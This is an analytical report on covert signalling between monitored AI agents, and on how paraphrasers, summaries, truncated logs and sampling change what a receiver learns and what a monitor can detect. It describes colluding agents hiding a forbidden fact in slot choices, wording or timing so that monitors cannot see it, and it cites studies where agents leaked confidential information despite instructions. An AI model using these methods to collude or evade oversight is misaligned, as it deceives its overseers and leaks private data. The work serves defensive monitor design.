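# How noise and lossy logging affect covert signalling between monitored AI systems

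## The agents, the monitor and the measures of a hidden signal

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task by reading, deciding and calling other software. Companies run such agents in groups, and the agents coordinate by sending each other messages, mostly in ordinary language. A monitor, which may be a person or another program, reads those messages or a stored record of them (the log). Agents signal covertly when they pass information to each other in a form meant to escape the monitor's notice. Software along the way often rewrites messages, shortens them or drops parts before they reach the other agent or the log. It isn't obvious whether these changes make covert signalling harder or easier.

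The example used throughout is a hospital's records agent and an outside company's booking agent that arrange appointments together. The booking agent needs to know which clinic the patient should visit and how soon. It doesn't need to know whether the patient has a particular diagnosis on record, and the hospital forbids the records agent to tell it. The records agent, which knows this yes-or-no fact, is the sender, and the booking agent is the receiver. A monitor has the job of noticing if the fact gets across anyway. If the two agents coordinate against the hospital's rules, that is collusion, and a covert signal is one way to do it.

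Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) studied a case close to this example in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*. Their sender reads an incident record and writes a short message, which the receiver uses to pick one of 16 routes for the incident. The record also contains a private bit that isn't needed for routing. With a small open-weight language model as the sender, the private bit could be recovered from the message in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was only slightly lower than with an honest sender (98.60% against 98.90%). Larger models don't always need outside help to convey private information. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that some frontier agents conveyed a finding they had been told to keep confidential, although a monitor screened every message.

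### The prisoners and the bill

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published the prisoners' problem, in which two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will end the correspondence at the first sign of a secret. They must therefore hide their plans in letters that look innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same roles for language models, with an auditor in place of the warden.

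*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had approached the problem from computer security eleven years before Simmons. A customer gives confidential data to a service program. The program's owner must not learn the data but must receive a copy of the bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating it requires more far-reaching measures, such as letting the customer calculate the bill.

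Lampson's terms differ slightly from later usage. He classed the bill as a "legitimate channel" and reserved "covert channel" for paths that nobody intended for communication, such as the load one program puts on a shared computer. In this report, a covert signal can travel by either kind of path.

Lampson pointed out in 1973 that the load on a shared computer is a noisy channel, and that suitable coding can still send information through it reliably as long as the program has any effect on the load. The rate may be very low. To block the channel completely, the operating system would have to hold the program's visible behaviour to the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing it down or adding spurious disk activity. That takes a lot of resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the channel's capacity. In *A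 Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) recasts the billing example with AI agents as the service and its owner, and warns that even a one-bit leak can do great harm.

### Hidden content, hidden existence

Encryption hides the content of a message, but anyone can see that an encrypted message is there, so a warden can forbid it or demand the key. The prisoners need steganography, which hides that a secret message exists.

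Whether a signal counts as hidden in this second sense depends on what innocent traffic looks like. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives the example of the one-time pad, a form of encryption whose output looks exactly like random bits. The pad would be perfect steganography if prisoners routinely exchanged random bits, but no warden would allow them to. The innocent baseline is the distribution of messages the agents would send if they were hiding nothing. Every test for a hidden signal compares the suspect messages with this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. Anwar and colleagues stress that the baseline is hard to know for language models.

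Monitors differ in what they may do as well as in what they know. A passive monitor only reads, while an active one can also change what passes between the agents. Simmons's warden could read letters, alter them or forge new ones. Wartime postal censors also altered telegrams. In an often-told story, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

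Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, carry the distinction over to AI systems and split each kind of monitor in two:

- One passive monitor reads only the messages. A stronger one also reads each agent's internal state and can simulate what the agent would do.
- One active monitor can read messages and inject its own. A stronger one can also modify the agents' states.

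In the booking example, the monitor is passive if the hospital only stores the messages for later inspection, and active if a program rewrites each message before delivery.

### Measuring what gets through

The two quantities that matter are how much the receiver learns and how much the messages reveal to the monitor. The measures for both come from information theory and statistics. $X$ denotes the private fact, and $Y$ denotes the message as the receiver gets it.

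**Entropy** is the uncertainty about a quantity before anyone learns it, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy of the diagnosis is 1 bit if half of all patients have it, but 0.47 bits if one in ten does, because a guess of "no" is then usually right.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which seeing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is $H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose half the patients have the diagnosis and the receiver reads the answer correctly nine times in ten, with errors equally likely in both directions. The message then carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits about the diagnosis. Pandey and colleagues measure leakage this way. Motwani and colleagues describe the aim of steganography in the same terms, saying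 that the mutual information between the secret and the receiver's reconstruction of it should be above zero while the transmission stays undetectable.

**Capacity** is the most information, in bits per message, that can pass reliably over a channel. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

A channel that flips a yes-or-no answer one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits per message, so over a long run each reliable bit takes about two messages. If the channel flips the answer half the time, the capacity is zero. Capacity depends only on the channel, whereas mutual information also depends on how probable the fact being signalled is. For the diagnosis that one patient in ten has, the channel with one flip in ten yields only 0.21 bits per message.

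### Measuring what shows

For the monitor, $P$ is the innocent baseline and $Q$ is the distribution of the suspect messages. For example, if the clinic has two equally good free slots, an innocent records agent might offer the morning slot half the time, while the suspect agent offers it 70% of the time.

**Relative entropy** measures how far apart the two distributions lie:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_m P(m)\log_2\frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}$$

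For the two slots, the relative entropy comes to 0.126 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.119 bits, so relative entropy isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. It is never negative, though, and equals zero only when the distributions match.

Cachin built a definition of security on this quantity. The monitor faces a statistical test with two possible errors: accusing an innocent pair and missing a guilty one. If the relative entropy is zero, the monitor can do no better than guess without looking, and Cachin calls the hiding perfectly secure. If it is small, the errors can't both be small. A monitor that never accuses an innocent pair must miss a guilty one with probability at least $2^{-D(P\|Q)}$, about 92% in the slot example. (The bound is generous here. Innocent agents offer both slots, so a monitor that never accuses wrongly can never accuse at all.)

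**Total variation** is half the summed difference between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m |P(m)-Q(m)|$$

For the slots it is 0.20. This means that if innocent and suspect agents are equally likely to begin with, the best possible guess from a single message is right with probability $(1 + 0.20)/2$, or 60%.

Detection from one message is poor, but a monitor rarely has to stop at one. When messages are independent, the chance of missing a guilty pair falls exponentially with the number of messages, and the relative entropy determines the rate. After 100 slot offers, a monitor that accuses 5% of innocent agents would miss fewer than 1% of agents that favour the morning this strongly.

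Pandey and colleagues prove that leaking more information need not change the distribution of messages more. For example, two records agents might each offer the morning slot exactly half the time, one choosing independently of the diagnosis and the other matching it perfectly. Relative entropy and total variation between their messages are both zero, even though the second agent leaks a full bit and the first leaks nothing. A monitor that sees only the messages, and never the patient record behind each one, cannot tell the agents apart even with unlimited data. How often innocent agents send each message does limit how much a sender can leak this way. If they split two-thirds to one-third between two messages, a sender that keeps exactly to that split can leak at most 0.459 bits of an evenly balanced fact in one message.

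The sender in the researchers' main experiment slightly disturbed the distribution, and how much this helped a monitor depended on the information the monitor had. The researchers scored each monitor by its chance of ranking a random suspect message above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Monitors that looked for general oddities in the text scored 0.49 to 0.50. A monitor that had information about the sender's method scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16.

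### How messages wear down

All these figures assume that the receiver and the monitor see exactly what the sender wrote, but in running systems they often don't. Noise can randomise a message or coarsen it, and many processes do some of each. Randomising changes the message unpredictably, so the effect can average out over many messages. Coarsening maps several different messages to one, so the difference between them can't be recovered.

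A paraphraser rewords a message while trying to keep its meaning. It randomises if it words the same sentence differently each time, and it coarsens if it turns different sentences, such as "Tuesday at nine would be ideal" and "could she come at nine on Tuesday?", into the same plain sentence.

Summarising is coarser, especially for long texts, and it also adds randomness. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise conversations of different lengths. When a conversation had about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the summaries were 48% as long as the original. At roughly 96,000 tokens they were only 3% as long, and asking for a very detailed summary hardly helped. The models also produced a different summary each time they were run on the same text, and the runs agreed less as the text grew.

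Agents most often encounter summaries in their own working memory. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software shortens the agent's history when it exceeds that limit. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context Compaction Theory* how widely used coding agents do this. Codex and Gemini CLI have the model summarise the history, while Claude Code and OpenCode can also trim the results of earlier tool use before summarising. Other tools drop the oldest messages. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on managing very long agent histories, makes the coarsening argument that two different histories can end up with the same summary, and that a model with only the summary cannot recover which history it came from.

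Agents often keep the full transcript in storage while acting on a shorter summary. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to generate for a single query, which is why agents carry the old summary forward instead. The agent then works without the details the summary leaves out, but a monitor with access to the stored transcript may be able to read them.

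Logs also lose information through omission and truncation. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, covers calls to language models in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. By default, tools that follow the conventions should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because the text is bulky and often sensitive. The tools may let users truncate any messages they do record. The contents of tool calls are also opt-in, but token counts are recommended. A log built on the defaults could therefore show that the records agent wrote 180 tokens to the booking agent without including any of the text.

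Sampling removes whole conversations. OpenTelemetry's guide *Sampling* describes rates of 1% or lower as quite common for high-volume systems, and the system neither processes nor exports the rest. Some samplers choose conversations without inspecting them. Others wait until an exchange is complete and favour those with errors or long delays. This helps find faults, but would tend to miss two agents that booked the appointment promptly and correctly.

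Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, defines the monitor's evidence as the agents' messages, their tool calls and the timing of both, often for only some of the agents. A log that keeps all the text but drops the timestamps therefore lacks timing information that the receiver may have had.

### Where the noise acts

Path noise is any change to a message before the receiver gets it. This includes shortening the receiver's working memory, because the receiver acts on the shortened text. Log loss is any information the receiver had that is missing from the log. A monitor that reads exactly the same paraphrase as the receiver therefore faces path noise but no log loss.

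| Where noise acts | What the receiver gets | What the monitor gets | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the path | An altered message | At least as much as the receiver | A paraphraser rewrites each message before delivery, and the log keeps the delivered text |
| In the log | The message as sent | Less than the receiver | The booking agent reads every message in full, and the log keeps one conversation in a hundred |
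| On both | An altered message | Less than the receiver | A paraphraser rewrites each message, and the log keeps only a summary of the result |

The same program can produce any of the three rows. A summariser between the two agents degrades what the booking agent receives, while the same summariser at the entrance to the log degrades only what the hospital can inspect. Everything that follows depends on this distinction, because the word "noise" alone doesn't specify who is missing the information.

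## Noise between the agents and how much signal it removes

Suppose the hospital puts a paraphraser between the records agent and the booking agent, and the log keeps exactly what the paraphraser delivers. This is path noise with no log loss. The argument that it defeats hidden signals has four steps:

1. The diagnosis travels in some feature of the message that the booking doesn't depend on, such as its wording.
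2. The paraphraser changes that feature, whether or not anyone knows a signal is there.
3. Neither agent can predict or undo the change.
4. The text that reaches the booking agent therefore has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

Paraphrasing every message is attractive because it doesn't require detecting hidden signals. A monitor that looks for them needs some idea of what innocent messages look like, which is hard to know for language models.

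Information theory backs part of the argument. If $X$ is the diagnosis, $M$ the message as sent and $Y$ the message as delivered, and the paraphraser works only from $M$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;M)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Rewriting a message can't tell the receiver more about the diagnosis than the original did. (It could if the paraphraser also had access to the patient record, because it might add something the sender had left out.)

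The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so rewriting may not remove any of the signal. The records agent might signal the diagnosis by choosing between two equally good slots, and a paraphraser couldn't change the slot without spoiling the booking. Even when the signal is in the wording, a paraphraser can reword every message and still leave the wording slightly related to the diagnosis, which may be enough to convey it.

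### A channel that flips answers

The binary symmetric channel is the simplest model of a noisy path. The sender puts in a 0 or a 1, and the channel delivers the opposite with probability $p$, independently each time. The delivered digit has at most 1 bit of entropy. The random flips account for $H(p)$ of that, and only the rest can be about what the sender put in:

$$C = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

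In the table, the remaining correlation is $1-2p$, the share of correct readings minus the share of wrong ones. The last column covers a cruder method, in which the sender repeats the same answer and the receiver takes the majority.

| Error rate $p$ | Remaining correlation | Capacity (bits per message) | Messages per reliable bit | Repeats for a 95% correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
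| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 138 | about 270 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

An error rate of 11% removes half the capacity, and 45% removes more than 99% of it. Noise can therefore slow a hidden signal greatly, but it stops the signal completely only when the receiver does no better than chance.

Capacity falls with the square of the remaining correlation. Writing $\rho$ for $1-2p$, the formula for small $\rho$ becomes

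$$C \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72\,\rho^2$$

The square comes from how random errors add up. After $n$ repeats of the same answer, correct readings lead wrong ones by about $n\rho$ on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by about $\sqrt{n}$. The lead stands out once $n\rho$ is larger than $\sqrt{n}$, which happens when $n$ passes $1/\rho^2$. A correlation ten times weaker therefore needs a hundred times as many messages. That number is still finite, which explains Lampson's point that noise alone doesn't close a channel.

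Whether two agents can send enough messages to overcome the noise depends on the secret. An access key or a plan to close a clinic stays useful for months, and the agents may exchange thousands of messages in that time. A diagnosis, however, concerns only one patient's booking. If a booking takes five messages and each has an error rate of 0.45, a majority vote gives the booking agent the right answer 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The agents could instead pool their messages across patients, but at 0.036 bits per patient, they could reliably pass the diagnosis of at most about one patient in 28.

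### Random changes and merged differences

All of this assumes fresh, independent errors in each message. Coarsening instead merges different messages into one. If the paraphraser turns every offer of Tuesday at nine into the same sentence, the booking agent learns nothing about the diagnosis from the wording, even after a thousand repeats. A path that always delivers the same output for the same input has a capacity of $\log_2 k$ bits per message, where $k$ is the number of different messages that can come out. A sender with 16 ways to phrase an offer can pass 4 bits per offer if all 16 arrive distinct. A fixed template that merges all 16 reduces this to zero, but one that merges them into two groups still passes one error-free bit.

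Randomising tends to weaken every difference between messages without removing any, while coarsening removes some differences and leaves the rest intact. The distinction is useful, but the names can mislead. Under either kind of noise, enough repetition will tell two original messages apart if their distributions of delivered messages differ at all, but no amount will if the distributions are identical.

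A paraphraser might reduce each message to its facts and write a new sentence from those facts alone, choosing the wording at random. Two phrasings of the same offer then produce the same distribution of outputs, so the receiver cannot tell from the output which one was sent. In the binary channel, this is an error rate of one half.

At the other extreme, a channel with an error rate of 1 flips every answer. By the formula, its capacity is 1 bit, the same as a perfect channel, because the receiver can flip each answer back. Similarly, if a program replaced every word with a fixed synonym, and no two words shared a synonym, every sentence would look different but anyone with the list of synonyms could restore the original. How much a rewrite changes the text is therefore a poor measure of how much signal it removes.

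If a program picks its changes with a random-number generator whose output the receiver can predict, the receiver can undo the changes and no signal is lost. Making a random choice only once per conversation also removes little signal. Suppose the program tosses a coin at the start and then flips either every yes-or-no answer or none. The receiver learns nothing from any single answer, but can still tell whether two answers were originally the same or different.

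### Noise against covert channels in computers

Computer security engineers took up Lampson's problem decades before language models. They worried that malicious code hidden in a program with access to secret data could use a shared resource to signal to a program without clearance.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985), classed a covert channel's rate as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Rates below 1 bit per second were considered acceptable in most settings. The guideline also recommended that systems be able, where possible, to audit channels that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. It allowed some leakage because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users too.

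These thresholds had little justification, according to *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), published by the US National Computer Security Center. Its two examples show how much the right limit depends on the secret. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes, and the key stays valid for an eight-hour session, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. For an archive of 10,000 satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable, since it would leak only 18 images in an hour. The two limits differ by a factor of five million. The diagnosis is harder to protect than the key because it is a single bit, which a channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak in ten seconds.

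Gligor also reports that extra programs that randomly altered the shared resource cut the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%, so a leak could take up to about four times as long. The programs also slowed the computer. Noise from ordinary activity could have a similar effect, but the guide told analysts to ignore it when estimating a channel's maximum rate, because it varies with the type of system and how busy it is.

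Randomising worked much better in another of Gligor's examples. Operating systems commonly numbered their running programs in order, so a gap in the numbers revealed that another program had started something in between. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Handing out unused numbers at random could reduce that to a negligible rate with almost no overhead. This worked better because random numbering nearly removed the sender's effect on the shared resource, whereas the extra programs only blurred it. Gligor warned that the method may not add enough noise if there are few numbers to choose from.

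### Fuzzy time and rounded clocks

The best-documented use of noise was in the VAX security kernel, a Digital Equipment Corporation program that kept several virtual computers apart on one machine. Hu, who worked at the company, developed "fuzzy time" for it, a set of techniques that make every clock available to a program noisy. It was meant to counter a fast channel through the bus, which connects the processors to their shared memory. When one program uses the bus heavily, another program's requests slow down, and the second program can detect the delay if it has a precise clock. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, puts the channel's rate at more than 1,000 bits per second.

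Under fuzzy time, the kernel held back every event that a program could use as a clock, such as a notice that a disk had finished reading, and delivered these events in batches at random intervals that averaged 20 milliseconds. The receiving program therefore got about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sending program also couldn't detect when those readings took place, so it couldn't time the start or end of a signal to match them. Processor throughput fell by only 5–6%.

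Hu claimed that the bus channel now carried less than 10 bits per second. Gray learned from Hu's team that they had got this figure by building a sender and a receiver and timing them on the real system. That rate is only a lower bound on the capacity, because a better-designed pair might signal faster. Gray tried and failed to calculate the capacity. Hu's team hadn't provided a calculation because they believed the problem was intractable. Even for a tenth of a second of signalling, the calculation requires finding the best probability distribution over $2^{100}$ possible input sequences.

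Trostle (1993) modelled an operating system with fuzzy time and the same 20-millisecond average, and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, compared with the 10 found in the test. Both rates are far above the 1 bit per second that the Defense Department considered acceptable. Gligor's 64-bit key would leak in about six seconds at 10 bits per second and in just over one second at 50.

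Gray proposed an alternative called probabilistic partitioning, in which the bus switches at random between a secure mode and an ordinary one. Programs can keep accurate clocks. Designers can also calculate how much channel capacity remains for a given loss of performance, and can close the channel completely if they accept the full performance penalty. They could not make this calculation for fuzzy time, which also depended on good random numbers. Gray notes that the VAX designers had lowered the quality of their random numbers to produce enough of them.

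Web browsers later used a similar defence. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which a program with a precise clock can infer data it isn't allowed to read. Browser makers responded by giving web pages less precise clocks.

Rounding a clock's readings may not hide the difference between two durations shorter than a tick, because random starting times turn the coarsening into noise that averages out over many readings. For example, if a clock ticks once a millisecond and two operations lasting 0.2 and 0.3 milliseconds start at random moments, the shorter one crosses a tick 20% of the time and the longer one 30% of the time. A single reading is weak evidence, but about 200 are enough to tell which operation is running with 95% accuracy. If both operations always started exactly on a tick, the clock would give the same reading for each.

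### A monitor on agents' outgoing messages

In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) tested a program that intercepts an AI agent's outgoing text, images and audio and cleans them before delivery. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the program. The test used 15 methods of hiding data, each with a matching decoder to recover the data from the program's output. Metere measured the residual capacity as the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones.

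With every defence switched on, the capacity of 14 of the 15 methods fell to zero. The remaining method hides data in images. The program can only limit its capacity, by default to 3 bits per image, because removing the hidden data completely would ruin the images.

The default settings gave a weaker result for text, with an average reduction of 60.2%. By default, the program makes only changes that can't damage a legitimate message, and these completely closed the channels they target. It only logs what its more intrusive defences would have done, so the channels those defences target stayed fully open. A sender that can choose its method would choose an open channel and lose no signal. The program flagged every attempt to use these channels, so a hospital that read the log would at least have a warning.

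Metere's strongest results on wording came from coarsening, in which the program applied fixed rules to turn interchangeable words and grammatical forms into a single standard version. The decoders recovered practically everything without these rules, but when the rules were applied they were right 51.6% of the time and the measured information was zero.

Coarsening that reaches only part of the material is much weaker. In tests on images, Metere found that the receiver's accuracy followed a simple formula:

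$$P_{\text{correct}} = 0.5 + 0.5\,P_{\text{untouched}}$$

One treatment left a random two-thirds of the material untouched, and the receiver could read 83% of the bits correctly. According to the formula, if a paraphraser missed one message in ten, the receiver would be right 55% of the time, for a capacity of 0.007 bits per message. If the receiver could tell which messages had been missed, it could ignore the others, and the capacity would be 0.1 bits per message, about 14 times as much.

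Message timing showed the same contrast between blurring and merging. Rounding the send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace closed it, because the gaps between deliveries no longer depended on when the agent sent the messages. The program doesn't do this by default because it delays messages.

Gray's objection to the fuzzy-time test also applies to these zeros. They show that 15 particular methods failed against the program, but a different method might succeed. Metere also left out rephrasing by a language model, the closest thing in the program to the hospital's paraphraser, because its output varies and it needs a live model. No rewriting can stop an agent from signalling one bit by either sending a message or staying silent.

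### The last three digits of a bid

Something similar happened in US spectrum auctions, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies. Bidding runs in rounds, and in the early auctions everyone could see who had bid how much on which licence. Bidders could enter any whole-dollar amount above the minimum. On bids of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, the last three digits added almost nothing to the price, so a bidder could use them to name one of the 493 numbered markets.

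Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched 23,157 bids from an auction held in 1996 and 1997. In one case, the phone companies USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. USWest then outbid McLeod in Waterloo, Iowa, with a bid of $313,378, which Cramton and Schwartz interpret as a warning to leave Rochester alone. McLeod bid on Rochester once more, USWest made another bid ending in 378 in a different Iowa market, and USWest won Rochester. Cramton and Schwartz stress that such evidence is circumstantial and make no claims about what any bidder intended.

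Six of the 153 bidders regularly made bids of this kind, or punished rivals in the same way without the digits. They won about 40% of the spectrum. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.52 for each person covered, while everyone else paid $4.34. Cramton and Schwartz still found a large gap after adjusting for differences between markets, $3.06 against $4.41.

The direct effect looked small, with the government losing an estimated $12 million to $18 million on licences that bidders won after a successful warning, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But the economists doubt that this estimate captures the whole effect. Bidders had reason to send warnings mainly where competition was already pushing prices up, and the threat of punishment may have kept prices low in places where nobody had to carry it out.

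The FCC responded by, in effect, coarsening the bids. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes the new rule, which made bidders choose from a short menu, typically of nine amounts, so they could no longer put a market number in a bid. A choice among nine amounts can carry at most 3.2 bits, compared with almost 10 for three free digits, and the higher amounts are expensive to bid.

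Removing the digits still left bidders free to choose which licence to bid on, and that choice may have conveyed most of the message. A bid on a rival's licence straight after losing one's own was often clear enough as a warning. In the auction that Cramton and Schwartz studied, warnings with a market number succeeded 12 times out of 23, and warnings without one succeeded 7 times out of 14. There is no sign that the digits made a warning work better, though the samples are small and the coded bids were easier for the economists to find.

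Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions held under different rules. In the auction held before bid menus were introduced, 51% of bids were at the minimum allowed amount. In the three later auctions the share was about 99% or higher, so bidders had almost stopped using the amount to express anything. Yet under their strictest definition of retaliation, they found 38 apparent rounds of it in a 2006 auction that used menus.

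For its 2008 auction, the FCC also hid bidders' identities from each other until the end, but still knew them itself. In this report's terms, that is path noise without log loss. The number of rounds with apparent retaliation fell to 17. Bajari and Yeo conclude that the new rules probably made collusion harder, but they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes between the auctions, including the licences on offer, the companies bidding and the minimum opening prices.

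## Gaps in the log and what the monitor can still detect

When parts of the log are lost, the hospital's monitor works from an incomplete record, while the booking agent still reads every message in full. This reverses the FCC's 2008 arrangement. A hidden signal reaches the booking agent as well as before, so the gaps can only change the monitor's chance of noticing it.

An ideal monitor, one that makes the best possible use of its evidence, never gains from a gap. Suppose some test works well on a shortened log. A monitor with the full log could shorten it in the same way and run the same test, so it would do at least as well. The same holds for relative entropy. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of innocent and suspect messages, and $P'$ and $Q'$ are the distributions of what the log keeps of them, then

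$$D(P'\|Q') \le D(P\|Q)$$

This is the data-processing inequality again, applied to the monitor instead of the receiver. It covers paraphrasing, summarising, sampling and truncation, provided that the logging software works only from the messages. (A summariser that could also look up the patient record might add evidence that the messages don't contain.)

The size of the loss depends on which messages the log merges. Suppose the clinic has slots at nine, eleven, two and four, and innocent agents offer each of them a quarter of the time. A suspect agent offers nine and two 35% of the time each, and eleven and four 15% of the time each. If the log records only "morning" or "afternoon", both agents show an even split, so the relative entropy falls to zero and the monitor cannot tell them apart. If the log instead records only whether the agent offered the earlier or the later slot of the half-day,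 it still stores one bit per offer, but the relative entropy stays at the 0.126 bits of the original log.

Sampling instead reduces the amount of evidence. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that offers a morning slot 70% of the time, while innocent agents do so half the time. The agent makes 100 offers, and the monitor accepts a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Offers in the log | Suspect agents missed |
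|---|---|
| 100 | fewer than 1% |
| 25 | 34% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 1 | 93% |

In the last row, the booking agent has read all 100 offers but the log keeps only 1%, a sampling rate that OpenTelemetry's guide describes as common for busy systems. A monitor that guessed at random with the same false-alarm rate would miss 95%.

### A ceiling on detection

Ghanem derives a general limit on what any monitor can achieve from the messages, tool calls and timing in its log. The argument is short. A monitor accuses the agents whenever the log falls in some set $A$ of suspicious logs. Its false-alarm rate is $\alpha = P(A)$, and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set, so

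$$Q(A) \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds total variation by relative entropy. Writing $\varepsilon$ for $D(P\|Q)$, measured with natural logarithms (in nats, each worth 1.44 bits), it gives $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The detection rate therefore has a ceiling:

$$\text{detection rate} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ covers everything in the log that the monitor uses for one decision. When messages are independent, their contributions to $\varepsilon$ add up. If the log keeps only a fraction $\rho$ of the messages, chosen independently, at most $\rho\varepsilon$ remains, and the ceiling drops to $\alpha + \sqrt{\rho\varepsilon/2}$.

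Take a records agent that offers the morning slot 51% of the time instead of 50%. Each offer contributes about 0.0002 nats, so 100 offers give $\varepsilon = 0.02$. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the ceiling is

$$0.01 + \sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.11$$

or 11%. If the log keeps a quarter of the offers, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.005 and the ceiling to 6%. At one offer in a hundred it is 2%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

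The ceiling overstates what the monitor can detect. In this example, the best possible test would catch only about 1.7% of suspect agents with the full log and 1.3% with a quarter of it. When $\varepsilon$ is about 2 nats or more, the formula is useless because it allows a detection rate of 100%. The formula can show that detection is hopeless, but a high ceiling is no reason to expect detection to succeed. Ghanem's paper describes an experiment to compare real detectors with this ceiling, but has no measurements yet.

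Sampling mostly delays detection. A monitor that logs a quarter of the offers has as much evidence after 400 bookings as it would have after 100 with a full log, so the agents can pass roughly four times as much hidden information before the monitor is equally confident. If it logs only 1%, they can pass roughly a hundred times as much. Recording only "morning" or "afternoon" instead of the exact slot, as in the four-slot example, is worse because logging more bookings can't recover the lost evidence.

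More data helps the monitor only if it can link data from the same agent. If five sessions carry 0.02 nats each, the ceiling is 23% when the monitor pools them, but 11% for each session it tests separately. Ghanem proposes running the test across sessions linked by stable agent identifiers. A log that gave each agent a new random name in every session would prevent this, even if it kept every word. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues make the same point about language models used as judges, which miss failures visible only across several traces if they examine one trace at a time.

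### Messages that depend on each other

The rule that a fraction $\rho$ of the log holds a fraction $\rho$ of the evidence relies on the messages being independent, and messages between cooperating agents often aren't.

Suppose the records agent chooses a morning or afternoon slot for each booking and confirms it by text or email. Innocent agents make each choice as if by tossing a fair coin. A suspect agent also splits its slots and its confirmations evenly, but it always confirms morning slots by text and afternoon slots by email.

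A monitor that sees both choices can detect this quickly. An innocent agent would produce seven matches in a row with probability 1/128, so accusing an agent after seven straight matches gives a false-alarm rate below 1% and catches every agent of this kind. If the log keeps only the slots, the monitor sees an even split however many bookings there are, so the half of the messages in the log provides no evidence. Ghanem's bound doesn't show this loss, because the relative entropy of the full pair is infinite (innocent agents sometimes produce mismatches, which the suspect agent never does), and halving it gives no finite limit.

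Random sampling is less drastic, but the monitor still needs many more bookings. If the log keeps each message with probability one in four, both halves of a booking survive one time in 16, so the monitor needs about 112 bookings to collect seven complete pairs. If evidence fell in proportion to the share of messages kept, the monitor would need 28. With 1% sampling, both halves survive once in 10,000 bookings, so the monitor needs about 70,000.

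Dependence between messages can also help the monitor. Suppose every records agent, innocent or not, repeats the slot in a reminder message. A log that keeps half of all messages at random will contain at least one of the two copies for three-quarters of bookings, so it keeps three-quarters of the evidence about slots, compared with at most half under the partial-log bound. Ghanem describes the bound as conservative for positively correlated messages, meaning that it overstates the monitor's evidence, but in this example the bound is too low.

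If a hospital can't afford to store everything, it matters a great deal whether the software samples whole bookings or individual messages. A log that keeps 1% of bookings whole would supply seven matching pairs after about 700 bookings, a hundred times sooner than a log that keeps 1% of messages scattered across bookings, at the same storage cost. This helps only when the matching choices are in the same booking, because sampling by booking would still separate choices made in two different bookings.

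### Readers with limited attention

A person or a language model reading a long transcript uses far less of the evidence in it than an ideal monitor would, and may do better with a good summary that points to the relevant passages. This is a serious objection to treating log loss as purely harmful, and a fair amount of evidence now supports it.

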